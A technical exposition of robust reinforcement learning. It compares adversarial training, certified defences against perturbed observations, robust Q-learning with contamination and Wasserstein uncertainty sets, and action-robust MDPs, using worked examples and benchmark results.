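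In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, WocaR-RL needed fewer training steps than ATLA, but its robustness varied by task. For Walker2d, a two-legged walker, WocaR-RL with PPO needed 2 million steps and ATLA needed 10 million. With a radius of 0.05, the WocaR-RL agent averaged 4,579 without an attack and 3,791 under the strongest one. In Ant, with a radius of 0.15, the corresponding averages were 5,501 and −637.

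### What a certificate covers

Convex relaxation can also prove that no observation in B(s) changes the agent's action, but the proof can fail if the computed bounds are too loose. The simplest version tracks an interval for each unit of the network. Suppose an input z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, two units x and y both copy it, and a third computes 2x − y. The true output is z, which stays within ±0.1, but interval arithmetic treats x and y as independent and gives ±0.3. This overestimate grows over many layers unless training keeps it small.

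RADIAL-RL (2021) therefore uses output bounds of this kind in the training loss itself. Set-based training, a newer related method for continuous actions, passes whole sets of possible observations through the networks during learning. SA-DQN with convex relaxation is also related. Its tests used Atari games and allowed each pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255. In Pong, an ordinary DQN won by the maximum of 21 points without an attack and lost by 21 under attack. SA-DQN won by 21 in both cases, and the certificate covered every action in 50 test episodes.

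Certificates for individual actions extend to a whole episode only if every action in it has one. The adversary can't change a certified action, so the agent reaches the same next state as it would have without the adversary, and the argument repeats. In Pong, every action had a certificate, so the return is guaranteed for the tested episodes. In BankHeist, 98.4% of the actions had certificates. If the uncertified actions fell at random, the first would come after about 60 decisions on average. From then on, the agent might be in states that it never visited in the test, which the earlier certificates don't cover.

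An agent can withstand attacks even when some or all of its actions lack a certificate. In RoadRunner, a chase game, only 47.5% of the actions had one, yet the agent's average score was about 44,700 under attack and 44,600 without an attack. When Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN for Pong with a gradient search instead of convex relaxation, it also scored 21 under attack, although none of its actions had a certificate.

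For continuous actions the certificate is weaker, since it only limits how much a perturbation can change the action. Limiting the effect on the return would require following the set of possible states through the environment's dynamics, which takes a transition model. Zhang and colleagues consider certifying the return infeasible for most tasks.

### Scores depend on the test attack

Without a guarantee, evaluators have to estimate the worst-case return by attacking the trained agent. Each attack is just one possible adversary, so the agent's return under that attack is an upper bound on the true worst case. A high return may mean that the agent is robust or that the attack is weak.

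Attacks can reduce returns far more than random noise does. In the 2021 experiments, ordinary PPO in Ant had an average return of 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 with random noise of radius 0.15. An attack that sought the largest change in the action reduced the return to 1,759, and one based on separately learned action values reduced it to 268. A learned adversary made the robot walk backwards, which reduced the return to −872. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 such adversaries with different settings and reported the most damaging one.

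Even a learned adversary can fail to expose a weakness. Nakanishi and colleagues tested PPO with the smoothness penalty in Walker2d at a radius of 0.05. Its return was 4,323 without an attack and at least 3,967 under four gradient-based or noise attacks and two adversaries trained with PPO. Two adversaries trained with soft actor-critic instead reduced it to 293 and 281. Under the first six attacks alone, the agent would have seemed almost immune. Comparisons between papers are therefore unreliable unless the attacks match, and older scores in particular may be too high.

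### Off-policy training without extra interaction

PPO discards its experience after each update. An off-policy method keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and reuses them, so it needs fewer steps in the environment. ATLA is poorly suited to this reuse because the adversary's experience depends on how the agent responded to false observations, and it goes out of date whenever the agent's policy changes.

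Nakanishi and colleagues remove the need for that experience. Because the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, a single set of action values serves both. If Q(s,a) already accounts for future false observations, then showing ŝ in state s leads to the expected return

V(s,ŝ) = Σ π(a|ŝ) · Q(s,a)

and the adversary's value for that choice is −V(s,ŝ). They call this symmetry between the two evaluations symmetric policy evaluation, and the method virtual alternative training (VALT).

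They also soften the adversary's choice by penalizing it for deviating from a uniform distribution over B(s), so it no longer always shows the worst observation. With a KL penalty of weight τ, its best strategy is to show ŝ with probability proportional to exp(−V(s,ŝ)/τ). In the signal example, a true signal is worth 1 more than a false one to an agent that always matches the signal it sees, so the adversary shows a false signal with probability 0.73 if τ = 1 and 0.52 if τ = 10. As τ approaches 0, this probability approaches 1.

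Each training step takes a stored transition from s to s' with reward r and computes the adversary's distribution over false observations of s'. It then moves Q(s,a) towards r plus γ times the average of V(s',ŝ') under that distribution, with correction terms for the penalties, and the policy is improved against this adversary. The VALT-SOFT variant trains a network to approximate the adversary's distribution, while VALT-EPS mixes uniform noise with the worst observation found by gradient search. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the value update in both variants is a contraction while the policy is fixed. As with earlier methods, the proof does not cover alternating between value updates and policy improvement.

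The base algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions random. The table gives results for HalfCheetah with a radius of 0.15, averaged over 20 episodes for the median training run. "Strongest attack" means the most damaging of eight attacks.

| Method | Environment steps | Return without attack | Return under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
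| PPO | 5 million | 5,917 | −128 |
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 5 million | 5,613 | 2,839 |
| ATLA with smoothness penalty | 10 million | 5,082 | 3,504 |
| WocaR-RL with PPO | 2 million | 4,388 | 1,566 |
| SAC | 1 million | 10,985 | −51 |
| SAC with smoothness penalty | 1 million | 6,350 | 2,026 |
| SAC against a learned PPO adversary | 6 million | 7,487 | 1,823 |
| VALT-EPS | 1 million | 6,027 | 4,647 |

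VALT-EPS was the most robust method here and used a tenth as much experience as ATLA, but its return without an attack was little more than half that of plain SAC. VALT-EPS also did much better than SAC trained against a separate adversary. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that two separate learners have trouble converging to an exact equilibrium, and that softening the adversary makes the target easier to reach.

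The advantage does not hold on every task. In Walker2d, SAC with only the smoothness penalty scored 5,180 under the strongest attack, while VALT-SOFT scored 4,981. In Ant, VALT-SOFT scored 2,757 after 3 million steps, while PPO with the smoothness penalty scored 3,196 after 10 million. In Hopper, the attack lowered plain SAC's score only from 3,199 to 2,979, so a defense could recover little.

### How strong the training adversary should be

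Suppose the adversary in the signal example lies with probability q. Matching then earns 1 − q per step on average, and waiting earns 0.6. If q is above 0.4, the agent learns to wait and ignore the signal, so it does no better when the signals are true. If q is close to 0, it learns the same policy as it would without an adversary. Frequent lying is a worse problem in longer tasks, because a robot that falls at every attempt gets almost no reward to learn from. Nakanishi and colleagues encountered this in Ant, where VALT-SOFT broke down if the agent collected all its data under attack. An even mix of true and perturbed observations generally worked.

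A single radius can also be too large in one state and too small in another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground an agent can recover from large errors. On the bridge a small one may be fatal, and if there is no other way across, strong attacks there make the task impossible. They therefore limit the damage instead of the radius. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, in every state and for every action,

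Q_attack(s,a) ≥ Q_worst(s,a) + α · ( Q_nominal(s,a) − Q_worst(s,a) )

where Q_nominal is the best achievable value without an attack, Q_worst the best achievable under the strongest attack, and Q_attack the best achievable under the attack in question. With α = 1 the attack may do no damage, and with α = 0 it may do as much as the strongest attack. If an action is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the strongest, then α = 0.6 requires that at least 6.8 remain achievable.

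Since the best achievable values are unknown in large problems, Schott and colleagues use those of a slowly updated copy of the current policy. A standard gradient attack picks the direction of the perturbation, and the size is set as follows:

1. One network estimates the return under constant perturbation sizes. Its estimates for size 0 and for the nominal maximum, 0.3, give the two ends of the gap.
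2. Another network predicts the return if the next perturbation has a given size and later ones follow the α rule.
3. The method checks 40 sizes, starting at 0.3 and shrinking by a quarter each time, and takes the largest whose predicted return meets the requirement.
4. It draws the actual size from an exponential distribution that exceeds this limit only 1% of the time, with a cap of 0.5.

The average size under this distribution is about 22% of the limit, so most perturbations are mild. The rare large ones give the networks data on strong attacks.

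Schott and colleagues started from a SAC agent trained on HalfCheetah for 20 million steps and continued training it for another 30 million under attack. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns across the whole range of test perturbations, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained with one constant perturbation size did well at that size and worse at others. Training with sizes drawn uniformly at random gave broader robustness, but in the main comparison the agent with α = 0.6 scored higher at every size tested and without an attack. With two other kinds of attack, some specialised agents were slightly better at particular sizes.

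This evidence is narrower than the evidence for VALT. It covers one task, with three training runs per setting, and the tests used random noise and gradient attacks but no learned adversary. The radii are also not comparable, because Schott and colleagues limit the total length of the perturbation, whereas the earlier experiments limit each sensor reading separately. With HalfCheetah's 17 readings, a limit of 0.15 on each allows a total length of up to 0.62.

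### Training from logged data

The smoothness penalty works unchanged with only a fixed log of past transitions, because it needs only recorded states and the policy network. ATLA cannot be used, because its adversary must observe what happens after the agent acts on a false observation. VALT reuses old transitions, but it also keeps adding new ones that correct its action values as the policy changes, and a fixed log cannot provide this correction. The worst-case calculation needs Q(s,a) for actions the agent would take in s after a false observation, and the log may contain no examples of those actions in s.

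RORL (robust offline reinforcement learning), a method from 2022, combines smoothing with caution about gaps in the logged data. It penalises differences in the policy and the action values between logged states and nearby ones. It also trains several value networks and lowers the estimates at these nearby states where the networks disagree, so that the agent does not rely on values the data cannot support. This can protect against small sensor errors near logged states, but the agent still cannot learn the consequences of mistakes that the log does not contain. If a walking robot's log contains no falls, the estimated value of a torque that would topple it is a guess, and a search for the most harmful false observation may miss the one that causes a fall.

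## Perturbing the next state in the value update

A false observation can lead the agent to a worse action but cannot change where an action leads, as a heavier load or a slippery floor does. To prepare for such changes, the agent needs the minimum over transition distributions in the robust Bellman equation, even though it cannot sample the worse distributions. But the Q-learning target, r + γV(s'), uses the next state s' only to look up its value, and the agent's table has a value estimate for every state. The agent can therefore substitute a worse state for s' without having experienced that transition.

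### A jump to the worst state

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, applied this idea to the contamination set. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the adversary in this set as nature, which may perturb a transition arbitrarily with a small probability, here R. The worst it can do is to jump to the state with the lowest value, so the lowest expected value after action a in state s is

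(1−R) · Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s') + R · min over x of V(x)

where the sum runs over next states and x over all states. Only the first term depends on the kernel. It is an ordinary average, so a single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of it, and the second term comes from the agent's own table. After a transition from s to s' with reward r, robust Q-learning moves Q(s,a) a little towards

r + γ(1−R) · V(s') + γR · min over x of V(x)

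where V(x) is the highest action value in state x. With R = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. The method needs no more memory either. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table of action values has 10,000 entries, while a stored kernel would have 10 million.

Wang and Zou prove that the estimates converge to the optimal robust action values with probability 1 if the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one. They also bound the number of transitions needed to bring every estimate within ε of its true value. Up to logarithmic factors, it is of the order

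1 / ( μ(1−γ)⁵ε² ) + t / ( μ(1−γ) )

where μ is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair and t is the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. Ordinary Q-learning has the same bound apart from a constant factor. An earlier model-free method used an uncertainty set that was no longer centred on the nominal kernel, and its convergence proof excluded discount factors close to 1. Robust Q-learning has no such restriction.

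Wang and Zou trained the agent in a disturbed environment, where each move led to a random state with probability p, and then tested it without the disturbance. The tasks included FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning in both, and its advantage grew with p and R. This result does not follow from the theory, because the test environment lies outside the uncertainty set. Every kernel in the set keeps at least a share 1−R of the random jumps, and the test environment has none.

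A test on Taxi, a small navigation task, fits the theory better. With probability p, the test environment sent the agent to the state with the lowest estimated value. Robust Q-learning earned more reward, and varied less between runs, than an agent trained against a learned adversary that chose the next state. Training against the adversary also required moving the agent to the chosen states, which robust Q-learning never does.

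The minimum over all states is hard to compute when there are too many states for a table. For a fixed policy, Wang and Zou approximate the values with a weighted sum of given features and replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. Their algorithm provably approaches a stationary point of its error measure. The ordinary version of the algorithm sometimes diverged on FrozenLake when the training and test environments were very different.

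### A shorter horizon

The contamination penalty R · min V(x) is the same for every state and action, so it cannot make one action look more dangerous than another. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that a robust MDP with a contamination set has the same optimal policy as an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ(1−R). This holds because subtracting a suitable constant from all the values removes the penalty from the robust Bellman equation and leaves the ordinary equation with the smaller discount factor.

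With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the new discount factor is 0.891. The sum of the discount weights, a common measure of the planning horizon, falls from 100 steps to about nine. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) obtains the same factor for problems with a failure state of value 0. It recommends keeping the original discount factor in tests and in constraint thresholds, because the shorter horizon comes only from the robustness objective.

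Once its estimates have converged, robust Q-learning can therefore differ from ordinary Q-learning only by giving less weight to later rewards. This can help if later rewards are unreliable, and it may explain the results on FrozenLake and CartPole. It does not teach the agent to avoid states where mistakes are harmful.

The two-route example shows the problem. Here the two goals, the stop and the fall are end states with values 10, 8, 0 and −20, and R is 0.1. If the adversary can cause the fall from anywhere, the field is no safer than the edge. The edge is then worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 20 = 7 and the field 0.9 · 8 − 0.1 · 20 = 5.2. The first move carries the same risk, so the short route is worth 0.9 · 7 − 2 = 4.3 and the long one 0.9 · 5.2 − 2 = 2.68. The agent takes the short route along the edge, as it would without an adversary, and it would do the same for every R below 1.

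A total variation ball of radius R would lead to the same choice. It contains the contamination set, and the two worst cases coincide when the nominal transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, the ball allows more damage because the adversary can take all the probability it moves from the best outcomes. Suppose an action leads to values 10 and 0 with equal probability and the worst state is worth −20. With R = 0.1, the contamination set lowers the expected value from 5 to 2.5, and the total variation ball lowers it to 2. The total variation set is therefore at least as conservative as the contamination set, although Wang and Zou call it less conservative.

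### Only states that some action can reach

A gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position, but it cannot carry it across the country. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore remove implausible jumps from the contamination set. They define the neighbours of a state s as

N(s) = { s' : P(s'|s,a) > 0 for at least one action a }

where P is the nominal kernel. The adversary still acts with probability R, but it must choose a neighbour of s. Their algorithm, adjacent robust Q-learning (ARQ-Learning), uses the target

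r + γ(1−R) · V(s') + γR · min over x in N(s) of V(x)

and the penalty now depends on where the agent is.

Under this definition, a state's neighbours include the outcomes of every action available there. In the two-route example, going "forward" from the edge always reaches the goal in the nominal environment. But the fall is also a neighbour of the edge, because "sideways" leads to it, so the agent must allow for a fall even when it goes forward. When transitions are deterministic, the agent moves as if the most harmful action replaced its own with probability R, but it keeps the reward of the action it chose.

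From the field, the worst neighbour is now the stop, which has value 0, so the field is worth 0.9 · 8 = 7.2. The edge is still worth 7. From the start, the adversary can only send the agent to the edge or the field, so it chooses the edge. The long route is worth 0.9 · 7.2 + 0.1 · 7 = 7.18 and the short route is worth 7, so the agent switches to the long route.

| States the adversary can choose | Edge | Field | Short route | Long route |
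|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Any state | 7 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 2.68 |
| Neighbours only | 7 | 7.2 | 7 | 7.18 |

The switch happens once R exceeds 1/11. The smaller uncertainty set thus produces the more cautious policy here, although its worst-case values are higher.

Hwang and Hong found the same contrast in CliffWalking, a grid in which the shortest path to the goal runs along a cliff. The agent trained with ordinary Q-learning learned to walk right beside the cliff. The ARQ-Learning agent took a path farther away and kept its performance when random actions sometimes replaced its own in the test. The agent trained with robust Q-learning using the full contamination set did not learn a safe path.

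ARQ-Learning has to discover the neighbours, so it records every next state it observes from s and takes the minimum over that record. Hwang and Hong acknowledge that this makes it, strictly speaking, a model-based method, since the record is part of a transition model. Its sample bound has the same order as Wang and Zou's, but the proof assumes that the record already contains the worst neighbour. Hwang and Hong expect this to hold with high probability, though it is least certain for rare accidents. If a robot falls once in 100,000 moves, the agent may train for a long time without guarding against falls because it has not yet observed one.

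The restriction disappears if every state can follow every other with any nonzero probability. N(s) is then the whole state space, and ARQ-Learning becomes robust Q-learning, as Hwang and Hong point out. Gaussian noise in a robot's movement would be enough.

*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) also excludes impossible transitions, but it lists forbidden next states separately for each state-action pair. This gives the trainer finer control, though the list can exclude too much. If it contained every state that never follows "forward" at the edge, only the goal would remain, and the agent would again treat the edge as safe.

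### A second agent in place of the minimum

Listing a state's neighbours is impractical when states are continuous. Hwang and Hong instead train a second, pessimistic agent to seek low rewards. At each step both agents start from the same state s. The main agent's action leads to s' and the pessimistic agent's action leads to x', and V(x') replaces the minimum in the target. Because x' comes from the nominal environment, it is always a neighbour of s. The physics stays unchanged, but the environment must produce two next states from s. A simulator can do this by returning to s, but a real robot usually cannot.

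The substitute is also inexact. The pessimistic agent learns which action would do the most harm if that agent stayed in control, but the target should use the neighbour from which the main agent would do worst. If an action has several possible outcomes, x' is one of them drawn at random and may not be the worst.

Hwang and Hong combined the idea with DQN and DDPG. In some tests with random actions or altered physical parameters, the new versions scored higher than the ordinary algorithms and than versions with the full contamination set. The ordinary algorithms could do better when nothing changed. On three MuJoCo robots, the pessimistic version of DDPG took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long to train as the ordinary one.

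In one check, they replaced the pessimistic agent with an untrained one that picked a random neighbour, and performance was similar. They interpret this as a sign that the method still works when the minimum is solved poorly. But it also suggests that in these tests the search for the worst neighbour contributed little, and that most of the gain came from averaging over nearby states.

### From a Wasserstein set to a ball around the next state

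When states have positions, the trainer can exclude implausible jumps by distance, with no need to record neighbours. Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, start from a Wasserstein set, which contains every kernel that moves probability by at most ε on average. For a fixed policy with state values V, the inner minimum over such distributions equals

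max over λ ≥ 0 of E[ min over x of ( V(x) + λ · ( d(x,s') − ε ) ) ]

where d is the distance between states and E is the average over next states s' from the nominal kernel. This dual form contains no unknown distribution. The number λ acts as a price. The adversary may replace s' with any other state x, but it pays λ for each unit of distance, and the maximum selects the price at which it keeps within the average budget ε.

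Kuang and colleagues turn this into a target for a single observed transition in two steps:

1. They drop the average and use the one observed next state s'. This leaves the maximum over λ of the minimum over x of V(x) + λ · ( d(x,s') − ε ).
2. They recognise this expression as the Lagrange dual of a simpler problem, which is to minimise V(x) over all states x within distance ε of s'. If V and the distance are convex functions of x, the two problems have the same value.

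A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph. Under this assumption the target becomes

r + γ · min over x within ε of s' of V(x)

and the agent only has to search a small ball around a state it has observed. The assumption can hold in problems with a finite horizon and linear, deterministic rewards, transitions and policies, but values are usually not convex. Kuang and colleagues therefore adopt the ball as an objective of its own, which they call the state-conservative MDP, and name the resulting method State-Conservative Policy Optimization (SCPO). They prove that the value update is a contraction for any fixed policy.

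Without convexity, the SCPO target can miss a drop in value that a Wasserstein adversary can reach. Suppose a robot lands exactly on a mark, every position before a point one metre past the mark is worth 10, and every position from that point on is worth 0. If ε is 0.1 metres, every state in the ball is worth 10, so the drop does not affect the SCPO target. A Wasserstein adversary can move a tenth of the probability by one metre, an average distance of 0.1 metres, and lower the expected value to 9. Kuang and colleagues note that a random transition can be close to a deterministic one in Wasserstein distance and still sometimes end far away. The two objectives agree if all the kernels in the set are deterministic, because the adversary then cannot split the probability.

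Random transitions create a second gap, even if V is convex. The Wasserstein adversary has one budget for all outcomes and can use it where it does the most harm, while SCPO gives each outcome its own budget. Suppose the next position is −5 or 5 with equal probability, the value of position x is max(0, x), and ε = 1. SCPO lowers the value of the second outcome from 5 to 4, so the average value is 2. The Wasserstein adversary moves only the second outcome, by 2, which lowers the average value to 1.5.

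*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that the worst expectation over an ∞-Wasserstein ball, where no part of the probability may move farther than ε, equals the average of the separate worst cases around each outcome, so the ball in the value update is exact for this set. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that this set limits the largest displacement, whereas an ordinary Wasserstein ball limits the average. SCPO thus corresponds to a proper robust MDP, but with a smaller set than the one in its derivation. It protects against many small shifts but not against a rare large one.

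### A changed state is not a false observation

The SCPO target resembles the worst case over observations, and the two are easy to confuse. The difference lies in the state at which the action takes effect:

- False observation: min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) · Q(s,a)
- Changed state: min over x within ε of s of Σ π(a|x) · Q(x,a)

In the second formula the agent really is in x and sees it correctly.

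In the signal example, this makes the adversary harmless. Suppose it may change the true signal after every toss. An agent that matches the signal it sees earns 1 with either signal, so V(A) = V(B) = 10 and the minimum is also 10. The target stays at 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10, and the agent keeps matching. With false observations, the best achievable value was only 6. In the two-route example, however, an adversary that moves the agent from the edge to the field reduces its return from 10 to 8, while one that only makes the agent confuse the two places does not reduce it.

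An adversary that changes the true state should target the state with the lowest value, even though this was the wrong target for the attack used to train PPO on Hopper.

### The gradient regulariser

Searching the ball for every transition would be slow, so SCPO approximates V near s' by its slope. Kuang and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any one dimension, which makes the ball a box of half-width ε. On a sloping plane, the lowest point of the box is the corner at which every dimension has moved by ε in its downhill direction. The minimum is therefore approximately

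V(s') − ε · Σ |∂V/∂s'ᵢ|

where the sum runs over the state dimensions. If the slopes are 30 and −40 and ε = 0.005, the penalty is 0.35. The agent learns to prefer states where a small push matters little. But the approximation sees only the slope at s', so it can miss a sharp drop even inside the ball.

SC-SAC, the version built on SAC, subtracts this penalty both when it updates the action values and when it improves the policy. Tests of agents with only one of the two changes showed that both contribute to robustness. SC-SAC collects the same experience as SAC but took about a third longer to train.

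### Tests on robots with altered physics

Kuang and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and an inverted double pendulum, with five training runs per task, and then changed the robots' mass or friction. SC-SAC kept higher returns than SAC in the altered environments, and the two did almost equally well in the nominal one. When mass and friction varied randomly around their nominal values, SC-SAC's returns were more concentrated at the high end. On the pendulum, however, the two agents had similar returns because only extreme changes hurt performance.

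Kuang and colleagues also compared SC-SAC with action-robust training, in which an adversary's action replaced the agent's with probability 0.1. SC-SAC had higher average returns in most tasks. The action-robust agent lost performance even in several nominal environments, which they attribute to adversarial training. However, they chose ε for SC-SAC by a grid search on Hopper but took the action-robust agent's settings unchanged from its original implementation, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

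Domain randomisation varies a physical parameter during training, so it needs a controllable simulator, which SC-SAC does not. Agents trained with varying mass coped well with new masses but poorly with new friction, and agents trained with varying friction showed the reverse. SC-SAC had seen neither change in training and was robust to both. The comparison covers disturbances that the trainer failed to anticipate, so it does not show that SC-SAC would beat randomisation over the right parameters.

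The radius ε must be small. Values from 0.001 to 0.005, in normalised units, gave similar results, while 0.01 reduced returns in the nominal environment. Zhang and colleagues allowed observation errors of 0.075 on Hopper, but a budget for observation errors has a different effect from one for next states. Every value update uses a perturbed next state, whose value already includes the effects of later perturbations, so small displacements accumulate over the whole episode.

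### What one sample can estimate

The contamination set suits online learning because its worst case is linear in the nominal kernel. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the same one-sample target to maximise the long-run average reward without a discount factor. They recover the contraction that discounting normally provides by measuring errors in a way that ignores constants added to all values. They prove that about 1/ε² samples suffice for accuracy ε. Their proof requires every state to be reachable from every other under all policies and kernels, so it does not cover cases where the robot can fall and be unable to get up.

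For total variation and Wasserstein sets, the order of averaging and optimising matters, as the random-transition example showed. Xu and colleagues use a separate sampling routine for these sets and reach the same order of accuracy up to logarithmic factors. Their Q-learning algorithm updates every state-action pair in each round, so it needs a nominal simulator that can start from any of them. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) draws N next states from the same state-action pair and averages over them before choosing λ. This preserves the adversary's shared budget, which SCPO does not.

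*Robust Q-learning for mean-field control under Wasserstein uncertainty in common noise* (2026) extends this approach to large populations of identical agents that face common random shocks. It places the Wasserstein set around the distribution of the shocks and reduces the worst case to an optimisation over one number. It also bounds the error after a finite number of updates.

Chi-square sets limit the average squared relative change in the probabilities. Their worst case involves the square root of an average of squares, which cannot be estimated from one transition without bias. For example, if a quantity is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average of its squares is 2 and the root of that average is about 1.41, but taking the root of each square first and then averaging gives 1. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*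 (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) rewrites the target as an optimisation problem that avoids this bias and holds the target fixed over blocks of updates. Its error bound holds for every discount factor below 1 and needs only one continuous stream of nominal experience.

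## Replacing the action with a fixed probability

ARQ-Learning protects against moves to any neighbouring state, but the agent first has to discover which states those are. If the adversary picks an action instead of a next state, the agent can skip this step because it already knows its own actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines such a problem, the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP). At each step the agent sees the true state and chooses an action, but with probability ρ the environment executes the adversary's action instead. The reward and next state depend on the executed action.

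If the agent follows the policy π and the adversary the policy ν, the environment executes action a in state s with probability

(1−ρ) · π(a|s) + ρ · ν(a|s)

The value of π is its expected return under the worst ν, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value. Since the adversary may also pick the agent's own action, it can reproduce any replacement probability below ρ. The worst-case value is therefore a lower bound on the expected return whenever actions are replaced with probability at most ρ at each step, whether maliciously or at random.

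Tessler and colleagues intend the model for abrupt disturbances, such as a sudden push. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, add the examples of failing actuators and patients who refuse, forget or overdose on a prescribed drug. The model suits brief faults better than lasting ones. A motor that jams and stays jammed spoils every later command, which the model cannot represent with any ρ below 1.

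### Why neither side needs to randomise

The optimal values satisfy

V(s) = (1−ρ) · max over a of Q(s,a) + ρ · min over b of Q(s,b)

where Q(s,a) follows from V as in an ordinary MDP. It is the value of executing a now and facing possible replacements from the next step on. Choosing a is worth less, since the adversary may replace it at once.

The right-hand side is still a contraction with factor γ, because it averages a maximum and a minimum with weights that sum to 1. Value iteration is therefore guaranteed to converge while the agent optimises its policy, unlike the corresponding scheme for false observations.

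To see why a deterministic policy suffices, let both sides randomise. The value of the current state is then

(1−ρ) · Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) + ρ · Σ ν(b|s) · Q(s,b)

with sums over actions. The agent's probabilities appear only in the first sum and the adversary's only in the second. The agent does best by putting all its probability on the action with the highest value, whatever the adversary does, and the adversary does best by putting all of its own on the action with the lowest.

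For the same reason, the order in which the two sides commit makes no difference, although it does in most two-player games. For example, if two players each show a coin and one of them wins when the coins match, a player who reveals a fixed choice first will lose, so both have to randomise. The outcome of that game depends on the combination of choices, whereas in a PR-MDP the environment executes either one action or the other. Even an adversary that sees the agent's action before choosing its own gains nothing. Tessler and colleagues prove that the maximum over policies of the minimum over adversaries equals the minimum over adversaries of the maximum over policies, with deterministic policies on both sides. Their proof also covers continuous actions if the action set is closed and bounded and rewards and transitions vary continuously with the action.

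### How replacement changes the agent's choices

The adversary's term, ρ · min over b of Q(s,b), is the same for every action the agent might choose in s, so it doesn't affect how those actions rank. Replacing the action can change the agent's choice only through the values of later states, which are included in Q.

In the signal example no such change occurs, because the next signal doesn't depend on the action. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary causes a mismatch in one step out of ten, so matching earns 0.9 on average. Waiting earns 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54, since the adversary replaces waiting just as often. The agent still matches, and with γ = 0.9 each signal has value 9 instead of 10.

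The agent would do the same for every ρ below 1. At ρ = 0.5, matching earns 0.5 per step and waiting earns 0.3. If the signals were false half the time instead, the agent would do better to wait. An agent can protect itself against false observations by ignoring them, but its only protection against replaced actions is to move to states where the worst available action does less harm.

The two-route example offers such a choice. At the edge the agent goes forward and the adversary goes sideways, so the edge is worth 10(1−ρ) − 20ρ = 10 − 30ρ. The field is worth 8(1−ρ) = 8 − 8ρ. The two values are equal at ρ = 1/11. Above that, the field is worth more, so the agent takes the long route. The adversary can also replace the first move, so the value of the start is 1−ρ times the value of the better place plus ρ times the value of the worse one.

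| ρ | Edge | Field | Best first move | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Short | 10 |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 7.6 | Short | 8.455 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 7.2 | Long | 7.18 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6.4 | Long | 5.92 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 4 | Long | −0.5 |

The values for ρ = 0.1 match those that ARQ-Learning assigns with R = 0.1, because in this example the moves are deterministic and the whole payoff comes in the final state. At the edge and in the field, the agent goes forward for every ρ below 1, as it would without an adversary. Only the first move changes, because the adversary may still replace later actions.

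The result also depends on which actions the designer includes. Suppose the agent in the field had a third action, worth −100, that no sensible policy would use. Adding it would not change the solution of an ordinary MDP. Under replacement, however, the adversary would pick that action, the field would be worth 8 − 108ρ, and the short route would be better for every ρ below 1. A robot with a "power off" command therefore has to prepare for shutting itself down mid-stride, unless the designer removes that command from the adversary's choices.

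### The environments that replacement covers

Replacing actions has the same effect as changing the kernel and the reward together. Write r(s,a) for the expected reward of action a in state s. If the agent chooses a and the adversary would choose b, the next state has the distribution

(1−ρ) · P(·|s,a) + ρ · P(·|s,b)

and the expected reward is (1−ρ) · r(s,a) + ρ · r(s,b). If the adversary randomises, one averages over b. The agent thus solves a robust MDP whose uncertainty set consists of these mixtures. Tessler and colleagues note that the set is convex and rectangular, and that the trainer specifies it with the single number ρ, or with one number per state. They count this as a major advantage over methods that require a distribution over models or perturbations.

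Every kernel in this set also belongs to the contamination set with R = ρ, but here the adversary can affect the next state only through the available actions. The set therefore excludes a gust that carries a drone to a place none of its actions could reach.

The restriction is also tighter than ARQ-Learning's when outcomes are random. Suppose the riskiest action in some state is a jump that ends in a fall half the time. In ARQ-Learning the fall is a neighbour, so the adversary can cause it with probability R. An adversary that replaces actions can only make the agent jump, so its replacements contribute at most ρ/2 to the probability of a fall.

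Small, permanent changes in physics can also lie outside the set. If a robot's foot lands exactly on a mark in the nominal environment, every kernel in the set gives that outcome probability at least 1−ρ whenever the agent chooses that step. A slightly heavier robot might land a centimetre short every time. Its kernel gives the nominal outcome probability 0, so it is outside the set and the worst-case value provides no guarantee for it. Training with replaced actions may still help, but only experiments can show whether it does. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the approach cannot handle every kind of worst-case perturbation and recommend it for its simplicity and measured performance.

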